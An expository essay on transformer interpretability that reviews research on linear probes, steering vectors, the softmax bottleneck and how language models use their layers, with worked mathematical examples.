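Researchers can train shallower models to find out how many layers a concept needs. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), the linear probe for "mine" and "yours" worked even on an Othello model with a single layer. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that one attention head was enough, and that the linear representation grew stronger in deeper models. So one layer is enough for a usable representation of the Othello board, and more layers make it more accurate.

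A failure on the one-layer model would not have been conclusive. Even a readable direction may have little effect on the output. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that, at the same level of side effects, the best probe direction for truthfulness changed models' answers only 21 to 64 percent as much as the difference between the average activations for true and false statements.

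## Can one direction in the last layer produce any effect on the output?

After the last MLP layer, a transformer applies only a normalization, the unembedding and the softmax. If we ignore the normalization, a feature with activation a adds a·lᵢ to the logit of token i, where lᵢ is the dot product of the feature's direction with the token's unembedding vector. This is because the unembedding is linear. The values lᵢ are the same in every text, so the feature always changes the logits in the same proportions, and only the size of the change varies with a.

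Let cᵢ be the logit that token i gets from the rest of the activation vector. As before, the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is the difference between their logits:

ln [P(i) / P(j)] = (cᵢ − cⱼ) + a·(lᵢ − lⱼ).

The right-hand side is linear in a, so as a increases with everything else fixed, the ratio of the two probabilities always rises, always falls or stays constant. The forum post with the temperature example makes this argument about a one-layer model, but the argument also applies just before the unembedding in a transformer of any depth. It doesn't apply to directions in earlier layers, because non-linear layers still follow them.

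### Two values or many

In the post's example, a yes-or-no feature is active when the text so far ends with the HTML tag that closes a paragraph, and only three tokens ever follow that tag, in fixed proportions. Suppose they are a line break (60 percent), an opening tag (30 percent) and another closing tag (10 percent).

A direction with logit effects of 20, 19.31 and 18.21 gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, because ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 and ln(0.1/0.6) = −1.79. The differences between the logits set the proportions among the three tokens, and their overall size leaves little probability for other tokens. If 50,000 other tokens have logits near zero, they share less than 0.01 percent of the probability. A direction can produce any other fixed distribution in the same way, because the feature has only two values and a straight line can pass through any two points.

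Temperature has many values. Let a run from −3 on the coldest days to 3 on the hottest, and let the logits of "cold", "mild" and "hot" be −a, 1.5 and a. The probabilities are then:

| a | cold | mild | hot |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

"Mild" becomes more likely and then less likely, which is consistent with the rule about ratios. As a increases, the ratio of cold to mild, e^(−a − 1.5), always falls, and the ratio of hot to mild, e^(a − 1.5), always rises. The 1.5 must come from the rest of the vector, perhaps from a feature for the phrase "The temperature that day was". Without the 1.5, "mild" would never be the most likely word.

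One rise and one fall is the most that a single token's probability can do. Its rate of change is

dP(i)/da = P(i)·(lᵢ − l̄),

where l̄ is the average of all the logit effects, weighted by the current probabilities. As a grows, probability shifts towards tokens with larger effects, so l̄ never decreases. The difference lᵢ − l̄ can therefore go from positive to negative, but not back.

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) proves the same pattern for steering in a simplified model with a linear map to the logits. As the steering gets stronger, a few tokens only gain probability, a few only lose it, and the rest gain it up to a single peak and then lose it. The paper also reports such peaks in eleven language models steered towards concepts such as joy and evil.

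Most of those tests steered a middle layer, where the proof doesn't strictly apply. The theory also predicts that under very strong steering, the tokens that become most likely are those whose average log-probability increases most from texts without the concept to texts with it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that this held when they steered the final layer, but generally not for intermediate layers.

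### A word for both extremes

Now suppose writers sometimes finish the sentence with "extreme". On very cold and very hot days they choose it over "mild" by 9 to 1, and on mild days they choose "mild" by 9 to 1. The log-ratio of "extreme" to "mild" then has to be 2.2 at a = −3, −2.2 at a = 0, and 2.2 at a = 3, and no linear function of a takes all three values.

If the three kinds of day are equally common among pages that end in one of these two words, the best available line is flat, giving "extreme" 63 percent of the words' shared probability at every temperature. Even if the model represents warmth perfectly, the warmth direction doesn't help it choose between the two words. The average loss on that choice is 0.66 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural), about twice the 0.33 that a perfect prediction would give.

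A second feature, b = |a|, fixes this by measuring the distance from a mild day. Suppose the logit of "extreme" starts 2.2 below that of "mild", and the feature adds 1.46·b to it. The log-ratio is then −2.2 + 1.46·|a|, which has the right value on all three days. Two ReLU neurons in the last MLP layer can compute b, since |a| = ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a). This works only because b is a nonlinear function of a. If b were a multiple of a, the log-ratio would still be a straight line in a.

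The model could also drop warmth and keep only b, but then it couldn't produce "cold" and "hot" in the right cases. To get all four words right, it needs two directions for what a person would call one variable, temperature. A researcher who found only one of these directions would see only part of temperature's effect.

Moving along a single direction can make the combined probability of a group of words fall and then rise again, which can't happen to the probability of a single word. In the table above, the combined probability of "cold" and "hot" goes from 0.82 to 0.31 and back to 0.82. A single direction can therefore make a word for unpleasant weather likely at both extremes, as long as the word is different at each end.

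A single direction can fail to produce an effect even when the ratio of any two words' probabilities only rises or only falls with temperature. In the table, P(cold)·P(hot)/P(mild)² is e⁻³, or about 0.05, at every temperature. Suppose the probabilities on the coldest and hottest days stay the same, but on mild days writers choose "mild" 90 percent of the time and each of the other two words 5 percent of the time. The quotient on mild days then drops to about 0.003. Each ratio still moves only one way, but no single direction fits all three days.

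If we plot the log-ratio of cold to mild against that of hot to mild, the point moves along a path as the temperature changes. A single direction can only produce a straight path, but two directions are enough for any path in the plane, however it bends. In general, K words have K − 1 independent log-ratios, so K − 1 directions are enough. This requires that the earlier layers can compute the right activation along each direction and that the words' unembedding vectors are linearly independent.

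As the effect of a concept gets more complicated, each direction becomes less like a concept and more like a piece of a fitted curve. A shallow model has fewer other layers to do this fitting, so it may need more directions per concept than a deep one. That would offset some of the advantage of studying small models.

### What the final normalization changes

The normalization before the unembedding divides the activation vector by a measure of its size. When one feature is a small part of the vector, increasing it hardly changes that size, so the straight-line formula is a good approximation. But the examples above require features strong enough to control the output, and features that strong also noticeably change the divisor.

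With normalization, the log-ratio of two tokens is a straight line in a, divided by the length of the whole vector:

(p + q·a) / √(r + s·a + t·a²),

where p, q, r, s and t don't depend on a. This curve can turn around once, so the rule that ratios only rise or only fall no longer holds exactly.

A weaker rule survives. If the normalization only rescales the vector, it divides all the logits by the same positive number, and this can't change which of two tokens is ahead. The top of the fraction changes sign at most once, so two tokens can swap places at most once as a increases. "Extreme" would have to overtake "mild" on both cold and hot days, which takes two swaps, so a single direction still fails. (Some normalizations also add a fixed vector afterwards, which can break even this rule.)

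Normalization also limits how much a strong feature can change the logits. As steering gets stronger in the simplified model, which has no normalization, all the probability shifts to the tokens whose logits rise most. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that in a transformer the logits instead approach fixed values, which depend on the steering vector but not on the prompt.

### Hundreds of features for "the"

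The linearity of the logits also restricts how features combine. Suppose a one-layer model has one feature for the token "the" and another for physics text. Their effects on the logits add, so their effects on the odds multiply. If the "the" feature multiplies the odds of "quark" over "and" by 20 in ordinary text, it must do the same in physics text. If the true factor in physics text is 200, the two features together underestimate the odds by a factor of ten. A third feature, active only for "the" in physics text, can supply the missing factor.

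Researchers found many such "token in context" features when they trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. One autoencoder had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different kind of text. A latent for "the" in mathematics raised the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger autoencoder, a latent for "the" in machine learning text raised the probability of "dataset" and "classifier", and one for "the" in abstract algebra raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup".

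The researchers had expected to find fewer features, with separate ones for the token and the subject. They thought the model really did use combined features, at least in part, because adding separate effects couldn't make its predictions sharp enough.

They also considered a less interesting explanation, that an autoencoder might merge two directions that the model keeps separate. Training penalizes an autoencoder for using many latents at once, and one latent for "the in physics" incurs a smaller penalty than separate latents for "the" and physics. The sum of a "the" direction and a physics direction would also favour nouns from physics, so the sensible words that these latents promote don't rule out this explanation. Better evidence would be a combined direction whose effect on the logits differs from that of the sum in the way needed to predict the text.

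### All the directions together

A layer of width d has only d independent directions, however many features it holds in superposition, and the vocabulary usually has many times more than d tokens. In a table of logits with one row for each context and one column for each token, every entry is a dot product of two lists of d numbers, so the table has rank at most d. Taking the log of the softmax subtracts the same number from every entry in a row, which raises the rank by at most one. The table of log-probabilities therefore has rank at most d + 1, whatever the earlier layers do.

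This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. In *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017), Zhilin Yang and colleagues proved that if the true log-probabilities have a higher rank than the last layer can produce, the model must get the probabilities wrong in at least one context. They also hypothesized that the log-probabilities of natural language have a high rank.

Linear structure in the unembedding makes the limit tighter. Suppose the token vectors satisfy the classic analogy exactly, so that queen = king − man + woman. Then, in every context,

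logit(queen) + logit(man) = logit(king) + logit(woman).

If "king" and "woman" both have a logit of 10, the logits of "queen" and "man" add up to 20, so at least one of them is 10 or more. The model therefore can't make "king" and "woman" the two most likely words by a clear margin. The consistent gender direction that makes the model easier to interpret also restricts what it can predict. Real analogies hold only approximately, but Chang and McCallum found a related problem in GPT-2. In ambiguous contexts, it often couldn't give the highest probabilities to the right candidates if they weren't synonyms.

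In principle, a model can have tokens that never get the highest logit. If a token's unembedding vector is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. This seems to matter little in practice. Researchers who checked seven language models and 143 translation models found such tokens in only 13 of the translation models, and the tokens were all rare and noisy.

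### Testing the bottleneck

In *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, Izzo (2026) tested the high-rank hypothesis on Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. Izzo took about 84,000 strings from that data and counted how often each token followed each string. These counts give the distribution that would minimize the training loss if the model could represent any distribution.

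Izzo then replaced the transformer with a lookup table. Each string and each token got its own list of 2,560 numbers, the width of the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Izzo trained the lists so that the softmax of the dot products between string lists and token lists matched the counts. The table has the same rank limit as the real model, but it fitted the distributions far better than any of the trained models, including one with 12 billion parameters.

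The bottleneck therefore can't explain most of the real models' error on these strings. It is less clear that language as a whole has a low rank. The table had to fit 84,000 distributions, while a Pythia model makes about 300 billion predictions during training. Izzo points out that the strings occur about 254 billion times in total, so the counts draw on a similar amount of text, but leaves open whether the fit would stay good with many more strings. The sample also contains many easy cases, since half of the strings have an entropy below 0.24 nats, about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 94 and 6 percent.

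The trained models did badly on some strings that are both common and hard to predict. One such string, the start of a line of Java code declaring a text variable, occurs 14,151 times and has many possible continuations. Izzo measured error by total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The largest model's error on this string was 0.79. Among strings with at least 10,000 occurrences, error rose with the entropy of the true distribution (a rank correlation of 0.81). A good low-rank fit to the whole sample doesn't rule out the bottleneck as a cause of the errors on this smaller group.

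In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) chose a target output distribution, kept the model's weights fixed, and searched for a prompt that would produce the target. Random targets with moderate entropy were the hardest to match, even when the prompt could consist of arbitrary vectors instead of real tokens. Targets with very low or very high entropy were easier, and so were those in which a few tokens stood out.

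The bottleneck would produce this pattern. A nearly certain prediction needs one large logit, and a nearly uniform one needs all logits to be about equal, but a random distribution in between needs a separate value for each of thousands of tokens. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern in models with random weights, so pretraining isn't the cause. Distributions from other language models were easier to match, which suggests that the hardest targets are ones that models rarely have to produce.

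A model usually needs accurate probabilities for only a limited number of likely tokens. Basri and Jacobs (2026) proved in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* that even a random unembedding can provide them for quite large numbers of tokens. If the unembedding vectors are random and of equal length, adding up the vectors of m chosen tokens gives each of those tokens a large logit, while the other tokens get only interference from chance overlaps between vectors. By a rough calculation, the chosen tokens keep the highest logits as long as m is below about d/(2 ln V), where d is the model's width and V is the size of its vocabulary. For a width of 4,096 and 100,000 tokens, that is about 180. Small corrections to the sum can then set the chosen tokens' exact relative probabilities. Basri and Jacobs question whether the bottleneck significantly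 limits language models.

### Learning through the bottleneck

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, agree that the loss of expressiveness is milder than it looks. They prove that even two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token the right probability in any context. If the vectors of all V tokens are spaced evenly around a circle, an activation vector that points at one of them gives that token the highest logit, and lengthening the activation vector raises the token's probability from 1/V towards 1. With 50,000 tokens, however, the activation vector would need a length in the hundreds of millions to separate a token from its neighbours, so the construction isn't practical.

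They argue that the greater harm is to training. Each prediction produces an error for every token in the vocabulary, equal to the token's predicted probability minus its observed frequency. The unembedding reduces these V errors to d numbers before they reach any earlier layer, and any pattern of errors it can't express is lost.

In five families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, Godey and Artzi found that the lost part had 95 to 99 percent of the length of the full error signal. The surviving part is perpendicular to the lost part, so by Pythagoras' theorem its length is between √(1 − 0.99²), or 14 percent, and √(1 − 0.95²), or 31 percent, of the full signal's. These figures agree with the cosine similarities of 0.1 to 0.3 that they measured between the full signal and the surviving part.

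To see whether the loss slows learning, they trained eight models with the same layers and a width of 4,096, varying the rank of the unembedding from 32 to 4,096. The highest-rank model reached the lowest-rank model's final loss with only a sixteenth as much text. But a low-rank unembedding also restricts which distributions a model can express, so this comparison can't separate the two effects.

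Godey and Artzi invented a language in which every text is a single symbol repeated. With 1,024 symbols the models learned the language, but they did worse as the vocabulary grew, and with the largest vocabularies no learning rate that Godey and Artzi tried worked properly. Expressiveness can't explain this failure, because a model of width 576 can express the right predictions for any number of symbols. The amount of data might explain part of it. The total was fixed at 41 million tokens, so each symbol appeared about 40,000 times in the smallest vocabulary but only about 300 times in the largest, which had 131,072 symbols.

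If they are right, a trained model may not produce an effect on the output that its unembedding would allow. For example, Izzo's lookup table shows that vectors of width 2,560 can fit the counts, but the trained models don't produce such vectors. Poor training signals could be one reason. Another is that a transformer has to compute its vectors from the text with one set of weights, while the table could store a separate vector for every string.

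## Can the later layers make use of a direction placed in the middle of the model?

A single warmth direction can give "extreme" a higher logit than "mild" on both cold and hot days if an MLP layer follows it. Two neurons in that layer can turn the warmth a into |a|, the distance from a mild day, and add 1.46·|a| to the logit of "extreme". The same direction can't produce this result if it is placed just before the unembedding.

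The effect of adding warmth now depends on the text. One more unit of warmth raises the log-ratio of "extreme" to "mild" by 1.46 on a hot day (a = 2) and lowers it by 1.46 on a cold day (a = −2). A researcher who tested the direction only on hot days would conclude that warmth promotes "extreme", and one who averaged over hot and cold days would find no effect.

Later layers can use a direction only if they contain neurons that respond to it. These layers read the residual stream through fixed weights, so a direction perpendicular to all of those weights can't affect the output, except by making the vector longer before normalization. A linear probe could still read a feature such as warmth perfectly from that direction.

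### Three factors behind a small step

In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) work out what determines the effect of a small step along a direction. They measure how strongly a model expresses a concept by the total probability P of the tokens associated with it, such as "cannot" and "won't" for refusal. Let rᵢ be 1 if token i is associated with the concept and 0 otherwise.

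Let lᵢ be the rate at which the logit of token i changes as the activation vector moves along the direction. Unlike at the last layer, lᵢ depends on the text here, because non-linear layers follow. As before, the probability of token i changes at the rate pᵢ(lᵢ − l̄), where l̄ is the average of the lᵢ weighted by the current probabilities. Adding this up over the concept's tokens gives

rate of change of P = Σ rᵢpᵢ(lᵢ − l̄).

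This sum is the covariance of r and l across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

rate of change of P = σ(l) · σ(r) · corr(r, l).

- *Sensitivity*, σ(l), measures how much the step changes the logits of likely tokens relative to one another. It is zero if all logits rise equally, because the softmax cancels equal shifts. Shafran and Geva call it "capacity", but it is much narrower than downstream capacity.
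- *Responsiveness*, σ(r), equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when the concept's tokens have half the probability, 0.1 when they have 1 percent, and 0.01 when they have 0.01 percent. It also shrinks as P approaches 1, since there is little probability left to gain.
- *Alignment*, corr(r, l), measures whether the step raises the logits of the concept's tokens or of other tokens. It lies between −1 and 1, and a negative value means that the step suppresses the concept.

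The earlier table for "cold", "mild" and "hot" gives a small example. On a mild day their probabilities are 0.15, 0.69 and 0.15, and the warmth direction has logit effects of −1, 0 and 1. For the concept "hot", the sensitivity is 0.56, the responsiveness 0.36 and the alignment 0.77, which multiply to about 0.15. A step of 0.1 along the warmth direction should therefore raise the probability of "hot" by about 0.015, and the actual increase is 0.016.

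### How the factors behave in trained models

Shafran and Geva measured the factors for 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, at five depths from 20 to 95 percent of the way through each model. For each concept they made two directions. One was the difference between the average activations for texts with and without the concept, and the other was the weight vector of a linear probe.

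The squared sensitivity of a direction v of length 1 is vᵀGv, where

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activations, and p is the list of token probabilities. The eigenvalues λ of G show how sensitivity spreads over different directions, and (Σλ)²/Σλ² gives an effective number of dimensions. For example, if ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, this number is 10.

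The median was between 23 and 47, depending on the model, or 0.7 to 1.2 percent of the width. It was lowest in early layers, at 8 to 13, and rose to between 37 and 97 in later ones. The model isn't necessarily sensitive to a wide range of early directions, even though they have the most layers after them.

Part of this concentration comes from next-token prediction. If only K tokens have non-zero probability, G has at most K − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, whatever the later layers do. This limit can't explain the trend with depth, because the output distribution is the same whichever layer we examine. The sensitive directions also change from text to text, so the model can use many more of them over a whole corpus than in a single prediction.

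Later layers were 90 percent more sensitive to difference-in-means directions than to random directions, but only 38 percent more sensitive to probe directions. This makes sense because training a probe rewards any direction that separates the two sets of texts, including ones that later layers hardly respond to.

To study responsiveness, Shafran and Geva steered the models and had a language model judge the fluency of the output. As long as the text stayed fluent, the 2.5 percent of tokens that were most likely before steering received about 94.5 percent of the added probability. Random directions gave a similar result, so this restriction seems to come from the context. The restriction is still loose, because 2.5 percent of Llama's vocabulary is about 3,200 tokens.

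Alignment varied greatly between contexts. Shafran and Geva calculated the direction that would raise each concept's probability most efficiently in each context. These directions were nearly perpendicular across contexts in early layers, and their cosine similarity stayed below 0.2 for most models even in later layers. A direction taken from another context had less than a tenth of the local direction's alignment in early layers and at most 40 percent of it in later layers. The best direction may depend on details of its own context, so a shared direction can still work moderately well in many contexts.

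The effect of steering also depends on which token the vector is added to. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the final token was the most sensitive place to add a vector for green, but the alignment there was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the earlier word "green". Steering at that earlier word had 3.2 times as much effect on the probability of answering "green" as steering at the final token.

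The formula implies that a very small step has no effect if any factor is zero. We need experiments to find out how often the factors are low and whether the formula still predicts the effect of larger steps. Shafran and Geva steered at one of the last eight tokens in 16,000 web texts and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for each factor. When the other two factors were high, low sensitivity reduced the effect by 84 percent and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept suppressed that concept. Exactly one factor was low in 26 to 31 percent of the cases they classified.

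They then trained linear probes that could use only the 128 directions with the highest average sensitivity. These probes steered better than ordinary ones on a score combining concept expression and fluency, with a median improvement of 17 percent for Llama, 23 percent for Mistral, 57 percent for Qwen and 118 percent for Gemma. Detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The restricted probes often did about as well as the difference in means, which is easier to compute. Much of the gain therefore came from fixing a weakness of ordinary probes.

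### What small steps can miss

Sensitivity is a property of one trained model, in one context, near its current activations. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 2), where a is the amount of warmth. At a = 0 the neuron is off, and a small change in a leaves it off, but an increase of 3 turns it on. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found some evidence of layers that correct small errors. Such layers could also cancel a small change in a feature but let a larger one through.

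Shafran and Geva tested larger steps, using 64 random directions and strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predicted change in the output distribution closely matched the actual change. The approximation may work less well for feature directions if later layers process them differently from random directions.

The later layers may have the capacity to use a direction even if their sensitivity to it is low. Further training could make a neuron respond to the direction, which would raise the sensitivity without changing the architecture.

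### Errors that a probe can read but steering can't correct

In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) studied mistakes that a model usually avoids. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each question from a medical exam ten times. If at least six of the answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking".

A linear probe applied at the end of the written answer distinguished overthinking from other errors with 71.6 percent accuracy. This is a weak signal, because always guessing the more common class would score 66.7 percent. Balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, was 62.3 percent. A probe that distinguished overthinking from correct answers did better, scoring 81.5 percent at layer 17.

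Liu then tried to correct the errors by adding fixed vectors to the residual stream. None of the 29 setups reliably raised accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Vectors for specific kinds of error changed accuracy by −0.2 points (95 percent confidence interval −2.8 to 2.4), and a vector for errors in general lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The same method did steer refusal, so a fault in the code is unlikely.

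In the runs that Liu examined in full, steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers, so low sensitivity can't explain the failure. The changes didn't favour the right answer. Removing the overthinking direction from the activations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Liu concludes that the direction overlaps with computation the model needs to answer correctly.

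There may be a more basic obstacle. A fixed vector can make a model refuse almost any request because refusals are alike, but correcting a wrong answer takes a different change for each question, and a fixed vector contains no information about which answer is right. Consistent with this, a small non-linear network that computed a separate edit from each activation vector raised accuracy by 2.8 points. It corrected 140 answers and made 104 correct answers wrong.

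Timing could also matter. A probe for overthinking scored only 54.4 percent, against a chance level of 50 percent, when it was applied at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. The signal that a probe can read therefore arises mostly while the model writes its answer, and some of it may appear only after the mistake.

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found a similar gap in a model with only 3 million parameters. They trained it on a puzzle in which the player combines some of six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct. Near the end of the solution, the probes ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure about 94 percent of the time.

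Nwadike and colleagues built steering vectors from the probes, from differences in average activation, and by optimizing a vector to make correct answers more likely. None consistently improved the model's reasoning. The optimized vectors' failure is the most informative, because it can't be explained by choosing a direction that is useful only for reading information from the activations.

### Vectors that work although the output layer can't read the answer

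The opposite case also occurs. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors, which make a model carry out a task. To build one for naming capitals, Nadaf averaged a model's activations at the final token over prompts with 15 worked examples, then subtracted the average over prompts with none. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make it name the capital.

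Nadaf tested 12 tasks on six models, which gives 72 cases. Steering counted as successful if its accuracy was above 10 percent. An answer counted as readable if the logit lens, which applies the unembedding to earlier layers, ranked it among the top ten tokens for more than 10 percent of inputs at some layer. The results were:

| | Steering works | Steering fails |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens reads the answer | 58 | 3 |
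| Logit lens misses the answer | 10 | 1 |

One of the largest gaps is on the capitals task with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88 percent accuracy, but the logit lens found the answer for at most 5.6 percent of inputs at any layer.

The vector is the same for France and Japan, so it can't contain "Paris" or "Tokyo". It works more like an instruction, which the remaining layers apply to the country in the prompt. This would explain why function vectors tended to work best in early layers, mostly 2 to 8, while answers became readable only around layers 28 to 32. It also means that Nadaf compared two different things, steering with a representation of the task but looking for a representation of the answer.

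Some of the gap may come from the scoring. For capitals, steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, but the lens test counted only the next token. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's output. If the capital doesn't appear even there, the steered model may be writing something else first, such as a quotation mark.

Nadaf also trained MLP probes, which read the answer in five of the ten cases. They failed in the other five, three of which concern the colours of objects. There are so few possible colours that a control probe did at least as well with shuffled labels, so the test couldn't have shown that the information was present in those three cases. The safest conclusion is that the logit lens can miss information that later layers use. Nadaf didn't train linear probes, so the results don't show that the information was linearly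 inaccessible.

### A truth probe taken apart

A probe direction can affect behaviour even if most of its components do little. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truth in layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer deceptively and had it judge factual statements as true or false.

They used a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 latents to split the probe into parts, then ranked the latents in two ways. One ranking used the dot product of each latent's direction with the probe. The other used the average size of the effect that a small change in the latent's activation had on the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 of the two rankings shared 12 latents, a small overlap but more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

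Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of latents from the activations. The table gives the percentage of answers that flipped. "Shared" latents rank highly on both lists, and "probe only" latents rank highly only on the probe's list.

| Test | Shared | Probe only | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, 16 latents | 13.0 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Average over five seeds, 23 latents | 10.5 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
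| Held-out statements, 28 latents | 12.2 | 8.5 | 1.0 |

Removing 54 shared latents flipped 27 percent of answers. The model always gave a valid answer, so the flips don't come from invalid output. Removing the probe-only latents flipped fewer answers than removing the shared ones, although it changed the probe's reading nearly five times as much.

Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared latents partly for their influence on the output, so we would expect these latents to flip more answers. The small overlap between the rankings is more surprising. On held-out statements, the probe-only latents had about 70 percent of the shared latents' effect, so the contrast was weaker than in the main test.

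Another weakness of the probe ranking is that it ignores how active a latent is. A latent that rarely fires can't have much effect, however well it lines up with the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, 16 latents flipped 17.6 percent of answers. The probe therefore helps to find latents that matter, but its weights alone are a poor guide.

Removing these latents changed the model's answers to 90 of 800 statements, 86 of them from "True" to "False". The removal made the model less likely to say "True" whether or not the statement was true, so it didn't make the model more honest.

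### Questions with two steps

If later layers have to build on a direction, the model must write it early enough to leave enough layers for the remaining computation. Two-step questions can test this. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model can first identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for both names inside six language models. They copied activation vectors into another prompt that made the model describe what the vectors represented. When the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the middle answer first appeared at the end of "Imagine" around layer 8 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 17.

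Biran and colleagues suspected that models fail some two-step questions because the second step starts in layers that lack the necessary knowledge. They took questions that the model got wrong even though it got both facts right separately, copied an activation vector from a later layer back into an earlier one, and let the model continue from there. This gave the right answer for 32 to 66 percent of the questions, depending on the model and the token.

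These figures are an upper limit on what the method could achieve, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs. The evidence that the middle answer comes too late is mixed. In LLaMA 3 8B, the middle answer appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and 11.9 when it failed. In LLaMA 2 13B, it appeared later when the model succeeded (7.7) than when it failed (7.4).

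Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the timing more directly by supplying the intermediate answer. Shi took a description such as "the country of citizenship of" a named person and replaced the activation vector at its end with the model's own vector for the right country. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-7B, the replacement worked in layers 2 to 10 and failed in late layers. Over the two models tested, early replacement raised accuracy from 3–6 percent to 20–26 percent. Naming the country in the question gave 22–34 percent, so the later layers achieved most of the same accuracy with the vector as with the word itself.

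The same method explains a failure of fine-tuning. After a model learns through fine-tuning that someone is now a citizen of Japan, it almost always states the new fact correctly. But Shi's models correctly answered only about 30 percent of two-step questions that depended on the new facts, such as who leads the person's country. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 54 percent of such questions when they depended on its original facts.

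Fine-tuning had taught the model to say "Japan" without putting the usual vector for Japan where the second step needed it. When Shi inserted that vector, accuracy on fill-in-the-blank versions rose from 21–28 percent to about 55 percent. Adding a training term that pulled the activations towards this vector raised overall accuracy on the two-step questions to 71 percent. The later layers could therefore already carry out the second step, and the failure came from the earlier layers' output. Shi replaced whole activation vectors, so the result doesn't show that a single direction would be enough.

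*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the model it studies moves from the first step to the second at layer 5, but models may not always work in such a clear order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) reports that the final answer often becomes readable no later than the middle answers. On four-step questions in Llama 3, the final answer appeared at the last token in an earlier layer than the first middle answer appeared at the subject. A strict sequence of steps wouldn't produce this order if the decoder found each answer as soon as the model computed it. The model may be associating the question directly with the answer, or the decoder may be detecting the middle answer late.

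Even simple two-step reasoning can be hard to learn. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on prompts of seven short sentences. Each prompt gave three people's birth years and stated that three other people were each born in the same year as one of them. The models had to give the birth year of one of those other three. No model with 8 billion parameters and a trillion training tokens reliably beat the 33 percent expected from guessing. The facts were in the prompt, so missing knowledge can't explain the failure.

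### How much of their depth do models use?

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether later layers use the results of earlier layers at all. They skipped one layer at a time in the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layers' contributions changed.

When Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer in the first half of a model, much of the later computation changed. Layers in the second half mattered about as much for predicting the current token but depended little on one another. Skipping them only at earlier tokens had almost no effect on later tokens, except for a few layers near the top. The second half seems mainly to refine the current prediction, so few layers would build a new concept from a direction that first appears there.

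This is compatible with Shi's finding that the second step in Qwen2.5 keeps reading the middle answer until about layer 24 of 28. Late layers at the final token can read what early layers wrote at an earlier token, even if the late layers at that earlier token add nothing useful.

If models used depth to combine intermediate results, they should rely more on later layers for harder questions. Csordás and colleagues found no increase in this reliance with the number of steps in factual questions or the difficulty of mathematics problems. They used only 20 examples per level, so they could have missed a small effect.

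Csordás and colleagues also trained linear maps to predict the activations of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 from those of the 1.5-billion-parameter version. Each layer best matched the layer at about the same relative depth in the other model, so a layer halfway through the small model best predicted one halfway through the large model. They concluded that the deeper model mostly spreads the same computation over more layers. If so, doubling a model's depth would not double the number of steps it can perform on a direction.

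Later papers report similar results. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that the share of layers that combine features stays about the same as models grow, and that it didn't increase significantly in models trained to imitate the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues found that the top predictions in early layers are mostly common tokens, which later layers replace with ones that suit the context. But they also found that the number of layers needed varies with the task. When an answer has several tokens, the first needs more layers than the rest.

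The architecture doesn't force these patterns. Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and those models used more layers for later steps. Fine-tuning a Llama model on such problems mostly didn't have this effect. Later layers may therefore be able to make much more use of a direction than they do in current models, if training rewards it from the start.

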